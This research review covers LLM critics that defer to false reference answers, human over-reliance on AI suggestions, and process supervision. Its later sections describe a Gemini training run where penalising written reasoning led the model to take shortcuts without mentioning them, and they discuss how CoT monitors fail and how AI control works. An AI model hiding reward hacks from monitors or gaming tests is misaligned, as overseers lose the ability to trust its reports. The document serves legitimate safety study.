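In the first half of the experiment, the critics read 82 traces with wrong answers, and the prompt presented each wrong answer as correct. In the calendar problem, this would mean telling a critic that 6 is the right answer and then asking it to check the claim that 91 is prime. The critics flagged these traces 65.9 points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer.

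Critics given the false certificate also missed errors they were able to find without it. In 177 cases, a critic had named exactly the right step without seeing an answer. Critics passed the trace in only 2 of those cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false one.

Even strong critics flagged far fewer of these traces when they saw the false certificate. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% when blind and 19.2% with the certificate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

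In the second half, the critics read 50 sound traces, with a prompt that presented another model's wrong answer to the same question as correct. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the critic blamed a step before the conclusion, naming a supposed mistake in reasoning labeled as sound. Someone reading only the critic's report might find that diagnosis convincing.

Official answers to questions this hard can also be wrong by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 of the exam's physics questions, judged the official answer wrong or physically defective in 16, and used corrected answers in their own tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit the same exam and kept only 116 of 202 physics questions after removing flawed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the original set and 78.7% on the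 smaller one.

### Do checkers always follow the reference?

An earlier experiment by some of the same physicists found a similar effect on marks. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. The models' average mark differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks when they had no solution, 8.3% when they had the correct solution and 31.6% when they had a deliberately false one. Even with the false solution, the models mostly ranked better answers above worse ones, so they were still assessing the physics to some extent.

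The effect also appears outside physics. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that check the values an agent enters when it uses a tool, such as the ID of a rental car. In one test, they moved the text containing the right value out of the checker's view and left a wrong value visible. AUROC fell from 92–99.9 to 40–49, slightly worse than guessing. They then had a separate model work out the expected value from the full history, without seeing the proposed one. With this reference, the checkers' AUROC rose above 98.

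On simple factual questions, models can instead ignore the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told models to grade answers strictly against a reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. Many models relied on what they already knew. On one set of science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the instruction fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

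Models may overrule a reference when they are confident it is false and defer to it when they cannot easily check it, which would fit all these results. References for hard physics questions would usually be difficult to check. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, and GPT-5's result suggests that some newer models also follow a reference more closely when told to.

Keeping the official answer from a critic does not guarantee an independent check either. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), models answered each question themselves before grading someone else's answer. This helped when their own answer was right, but when it was wrong, they used it as a reference and were more likely to reject correct answers.

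### Early flags, late flags and missed errors

The next table shows where the critics in the physics study placed the error in the 107 flawed traces, pooled over all eight critics.

| Critic's verdict | Blind | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named a step before the first error | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Named the first error exactly | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Named a step after the first error | 20.9% | 34.7% |
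| Missed the error or named no step | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Giving critics the certified answer more than halved their misses, but flags on steps after the first error increased slightly more than flags on the first error itself. When critics named a step, it was the right one 42% of the time without the answer and 45% of the time with it, so most of the improvement in finding the first error came from naming a step more often. The traces in which critics named a step only when given the answer may have contained harder errors, which could hide some improvement in how accurately they locate the first error.

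Results were better on the 19 traces with the clearest errors, where the physicists and the debating models picked the same first error as the final labels. On these, the share of exact answers rose from 38.2% to 63.2%. The answer probably helps critics find some errors, especially those with an obvious location.

Yeadon and colleagues think the late flags are consistent with a critic that works backwards from a wrong conclusion and stops at the first problem it meets. Such a critic would tend to name a later step where the error becomes visible instead of the first error in the solution. The experiment does not prove that this is what happens.

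Critics located errors best in the revised condition, where they named the exact step in 41.8% of flawed traces. Seeing the answer after giving a blind verdict still helped mainly with wrong answers. Among traces they had initially passed, critics then flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers, but only 18.0% of the flawed ones with correct answers.

They also withdrew some correct flags. Compared with the control condition, revealing the answer raised the withdrawal rate by 41 points on sound traces, where withdrawing was correct, and by 19 points on flawed traces with correct answers.

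Critics did worst when they judged one step at a time, without seeing the answer or the later steps. They found the exact first error in 19.6% of flawed traces, and their balanced accuracy was 61.4%. One reason is that every step is another chance to raise a false alarm. A critic that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, for example, will flag about 46% of sound 12-step traces. DeepSeek-V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the sound traces in this condition, while Fable 5 flagged about 3%.

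This condition changes several things at once, so the drop does not isolate the effect of seeing the conclusion. But of the five conditions, it is the closest to overseeing an agent that must be stopped before it acts, when there is no final answer to compare. Tests that give critics a finished trace and a certified answer are likely to overstate how well those critics would oversee such an agent.

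### Right answers with flawed reasoning

The 24 flawed traces with correct answers make up 16% of the 154 traces with right answers, well below the half that ProcessBench's experts found in its hardest collection. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 by how the error related to the final answer:

- In eight, the error was in an approach the model was only exploring, or the model repaired it before the end. One model briefly claimed that a mathematical object had rank one, then calculated the correct rank several steps later.
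- In seven, the error was in a side claim that the answer did not need.
- In seven, the error was numerical or algebraic but did not affect the answer. In one derivation, the same wrong factor appeared twice and cancelled out.
- In two, the argument for the answer failed and the model was lucky.

One of the lucky answers was to a question about a violin with a mute on its bridge. Part of the question was whether a certain resonance frequency would go up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude of the resonance decreases, but it should have reasoned about the frequency. The answer was still right because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency too.

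The other question was how many values in a certain spectrum lie below 14. The model incorrectly reasoned that all the non-zero values come in identical pairs. The two values it treated as identical are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so its count of three, including zero, was still correct.

If only these two cases matter, an answer check would have missed something important in 1.3% of the traces it passed. It would have caught 83 of the 85 traces that had a wrong answer or reached the right one by luck. That is a good result for a check that takes so little work, but two cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. The standard 95% interval is about 0.2% to 4.6%, and the true uncertainty is greater because the traces include up to three solutions to the same question.

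The labels add more uncertainty because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 traces, and because labelling used the correct answers, which could have made subtle errors behind right answers easier to miss. The models were also trying to solve the problems, so the 1.3% does not measure how often an answer check would miss deliberate deception.

How much an error matters also depends on how people will use the solution. An incorrect side claim does no harm to someone who only needs the final number, but it could mislead someone who reuses it in later work.

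A much larger study, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), used a broader definition and found more cases. It looked for right answers that models had reached by guessing, searching or recalling a formula when the problem called for a derivation. In 3,528 solutions to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems, an automatic judge found such shortcuts behind 21.0% of GPT-5.5's right answers, 21.2% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In a separate test of three strong models on hard physics problems, the share was 5.2%.

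A shortcut can be correct, so these figures measure something different from the 16% and the 1.3%. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. A model estimated their size from the product's sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found the six primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model skipped the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so multiplying the six primes together proves the answer right. The shortcut matters much less to someone who just needs the primes than to someone measuring reasoning ability.

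The judge is also unreliable. It missed 39% of the shortcuts experts had confirmed, which is why Ren and colleagues describe their rates as minimums. But it flagged 17% of the solutions experts considered clean. Where real shortcuts are rare, false alarms could outnumber misses and make the rate too high.

### When people check with AI help

Human checkers can also depend too much on an answer they are given. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included spotting deceptive chatbot replies, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task, and answering factual questions.

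Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's confidence in them. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict.

On the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, about 35% of the total, people's verdicts were right 36.7% of the time without AI help and 20.6% with it. On the questions Sonnet got right, AI help raised human accuracy by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it), and reporting only this figure would have hidden the loss on questions Sonnet got wrong.

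A second kind of help had a similar effect. Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. On questions Gemini got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, although overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. The method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on one set of questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

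In one example, a chatbot gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, it replied that it had no information about their gender. The reference label for this reply is "deceptive", and all three people working alone agreed. Sonnet's suggestions included both the right verdict and the wrong one, and two of the three people who saw them chose the wrong one.

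These results do not prove that AI help caused the drop. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. The assistants also had no web search, while the versions of the models used for comparison had it on two of the eight question sets. Still, accuracy fell by a similar amount with two models and two kinds of help.

AI help can make human checkers faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. With an AI assistant that supplied citations, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement.

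The kind of help may explain part of the difference, since people can check a citation themselves. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them advice, similar to the revised condition in the physics experiment.

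## Grading the written reasoning during training: the Gemini 4 case

The critics in the physics experiment read finished traces, so their verdicts could not change what the models had written. A developer can also turn a checker's verdicts into rewards and penalties during training. The model then learns to write text that scores well, either by making fewer mistakes or, possibly, by only hiding them better. Some models in the maths experiments learned to get higher scores from a PRM without solving more problems. This matters more when an overseer reads the trace to check for cheating, because training may remove the evidence without stopping the cheating.

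### The safety argument for supervising process

Many safety researchers nevertheless wanted developers to reward steps. In 2022, Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning, published the essay *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, which places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train the whole system on its final results. At the other, they break the task into steps that people can understand, and supervise each one directly.

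One of the essay's examples is an AI adviser for business decisions. If developers trained it on outcomes, it would learn to make whichever decisions brought the best returns. Training it on process would instead teach it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to help evaluate them, judged good in advance.

The argument rests on four premises:

- Developers can't specify everything they want, so they train on proxies such as recorded returns. These don't fully distinguish results that are good from results that seem good.
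- A capable enough system will raise the proxy by harmful means if those are easier. Ought mentions compromising sensors and corrupting institutions.
- People can divide important tasks into short steps that make sense on their own.
- If each step earns a reward only for doing its own job well, the system has no incentive to game the final measure.

Ought calls this "safety by construction" and compares it to engineers' trust in the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Supervising process would also help with tasks whose results come too late to train on, such as a 30-year forecast, because a supervisor can examine the reasoning today.

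### Capability costs and unfamiliar steps

Ought concedes that training a whole system on one measure will almost always improve its score on that measure. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training overtook the structured systems that came first. Developers will therefore be under pressure to tune every component for the overall result, which leaves the components without a clear meaning. The maths experiments are some evidence that supervising steps doesn't greatly reduce performance, since reward models trained on step labels chose right answers more often. But those reward models only selected among finished solutions, and DeepSeek later trained a strong reasoning model by rewarding mainly answers.

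Human supervisors may also be unable to judge the steps. Experts thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was a mistake, and a system that finds new methods will produce many steps that look just as strange. Dividing a task more finely doesn't always help. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), an overview of work by Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, describes the problem of obfuscated arguments in debates between AI systems. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard ones, and its opponent can't tell which one contains the flaw.

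The team's theoretical remedy is to let the opponent give a probability for each claim instead of picking one to attack. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but it can't because of its own obfuscation.

Another of the team's methods, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to keep the safety benefit while giving up less capability. Suppose a coding agent first writes weak tests and then writes a program that passes them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later success reinforces the weak tests. With MONA, the reward for writing the tests depends on whether an overseer approves of them as part of a sensible plan, and the later success adds nothing. This removes the incentive for such multi-step tricks even if the overseer would not have noticed them. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose benefits the overseer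 can foresee, so it would still have trouble learning moves like Move 37.

Ought's argument is also difficult to apply to a chain of thought because it concerns systems whose parts people can supervise separately, whereas a single network writes both the reasoning and the answer. The network can carry out some steps without writing them down, as models do on two-hop questions. Rewarding approved text therefore does not necessarily restrict what the network does.

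### What Google measured

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, or reward hacks, are ways to get a high training score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs.

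The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

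The 61% drop is in how often the model used certain terms, not in how often it took shortcuts. Its solutions showed more signs of hacking by the end.

The share of silent hacks doesn't give the total either. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 were silent and 89 were not. The final share of 36.4% fits very different totals:

| | Start | End, if all shortcuts rose by 26% | End, if openly mentioned shortcuts fell by 61% |
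|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 89 | 80 | 35 |
| Silent | 11 | 46 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 126 | 55 |

In both cases the model takes more silent shortcuts than before. The number of silent shortcuts would have fallen only if the total number of shortcuts had dropped by more than 69%. The rise in suspicious features suggests that the middle column is closer to the truth, although those features measure the number of hacks only indirectly.

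In that column, openly mentioned shortcuts fall by only about 10%, far less than the terminology does. Both figures can be right, because a model might mention a hack once instead of discussing it at length, or stop writing about hacks it considered and rejected.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because models can learn new reward hacks in training without any such penalty.

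A hypothetical example shows why a model might learn not to mention a shortcut. Suppose an honest attempt earns 1 point 40% of the time and a shortcut earns it 90% of the time, but the model loses 0.6 points whenever it mentions the shortcut. On average, the honest attempt earns 0.4 points, while the shortcut earns 0.3 if the model mentions it and 0.9 if it doesn't. The penalty makes the honest attempt score higher than a shortcut the model mentions, but using the shortcut without mentioning it still scores highest by far.

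Dragan and Popa use the incident to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Earlier work, including *CoT Monitoring* (2025), found that penalising reasoning a little can improve behaviour, but penalising it too much can teach models to hide their intentions.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Cheng points out that Gemini models have generally controlled their chains of thought better than OpenAI's on the CoTControl benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

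### Do mathematical steps carry the same risk?

In the calendar problem, "91 is prime" is false whatever it reveals about the model. A model can avoid a penalty for writing it by dividing 91 by 7, which also leads to a better answer. In the Gemini case, however, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving out a sentence and still collect the reward for the shortcut.

Shah and Farquhar mention their team's framework for deciding when developers can safely train on a chain of thought. The answer depends mainly on whether a reward for the text conflicts with the reward for the task. In mathematics the two rewards mostly agree, since true steps tend to lead to right answers. A model also has to write out long calculations, so it can't simply omit every step that might be wrong.

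A model can leave out some of its reasoning steps, however. Each step it writes could trigger a false alarm, so a model that can do part of the work internally would benefit from writing less. An overseer would then have fewer written steps to check for the first error.

Penalties could also discourage useful guesses. A model might write "Perhaps 91 is prime", test it and find the factor 7. A strict checker could penalise the guess even though the model immediately rejected it. In the interruption experiments, paraphrases that removed expressions of doubt made models less accurate, so discouraging tentative guesses might also reduce accuracy.

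The closest parallel to the Gemini case is a sentence such as "I can't derive this, so I'll guess from the first few cases." A checker that rejects unjustified steps would penalise this admission and might accept an invented derivation instead. So a single mathematical trace can contain equations that are fairly safe to grade and admissions that are not. The maths experiments counted right answers and wrong steps but did not test whether step rewards made models less open about guessing.

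Developers can reduce the conflict by grading the solution a model writes up after its reasoning and leaving the reasoning ungraded. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator, for example, earned rewards for its submitted proof and for accurately assessing the proof's flaws. A grader can then hold every step of the submission to a strict standard. However, the submission may not show how the model found the answer.

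### The case for leaving the reasoning alone

Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to a network's activations when training grades only the answer. Training then shapes the chain of thought mainly by how useful it is for reaching the answer, so it may contain information that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Models caught exploiting flaws in a task have often written phrases like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this reasoning may be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

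Korbak and colleagues say that such monitoring can work because a model may need to write its reasoning down on hard tasks and may do so out of habit on easier ones. Training can change that habit. In the Gemini run, the model could still take shortcuts without mentioning them, which suggests that it had been writing about at least some shortcuts out of habit.

Training can still put indirect pressure on the chain of thought when developers ban grading it. The same weights usually produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also change its reasoning. Developers also read reasoning traces to find and fix flaws in training tasks. Over many runs, this could favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal the remaining flaws.

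Developers who leave the reasoning alone give up whatever improvement they could have gained by training on it directly. *CoT Monitoring* calls this a "monitorability tax." Korbak and colleagues think that process supervision might improve a model's alignment enough to justify a small loss of monitorability, and that an unconditional commitment to preserving the chain of thought could rule out useful safety methods.

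Some kinds of training may even make the reasoning more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for mutual information between its chain of thought and its output. In simplified form, this is

I = H(output) − H(output | chain of thought),

where H measures uncertainty. Suppose a monitor starts out thinking that a safe and an unsafe output are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If reading the trace makes one of them 90% likely, 0.47 bits remain, so the trace has supplied 0.53 bits.

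A model that hides its shortcuts would tend to score badly on this measure, because its reasoning would not help predict what it does. The method restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with degraded chains of thought. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. In principle, a private code could also have high mutual information with the output, so developers would still need to check that people can read the reasoning.

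### What the laboratories do

Shah and Farquhar see a "tentative industry consensus" that the chain of thought is worth preserving. OpenAI has a policy against directly grading it when training reasoning models, and Google avoids penalising its contents. DeepSeek-R1's training did directly reward the reasoning for keeping to one language, but this was meant to make the text easier to read.

OpenAI has also broken its policy by accident. An automated search found that some training runs had graded chains of thought, including runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, though not GPT-5.5. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

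*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assessed an early draft of OpenAI's findings. The reviewer thought the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. The reviewer also calls for AI companies to get outside feedback on the risks of their deployments.

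Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were also affected. Misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake, and later models could learn to reason the same way if developers used these models' traces to start their training. Redwood Research also says that Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitoring the chain of thought, so protecting it had not been a top priority.

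Google DeepMind is preparing for the possibility that chains of thought stop being useful to monitors. Shah and Farquhar expect their team would then rely on AI control, which is meant to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its overseers. The team has already helped build monitoring systems for agents that Google uses internally.
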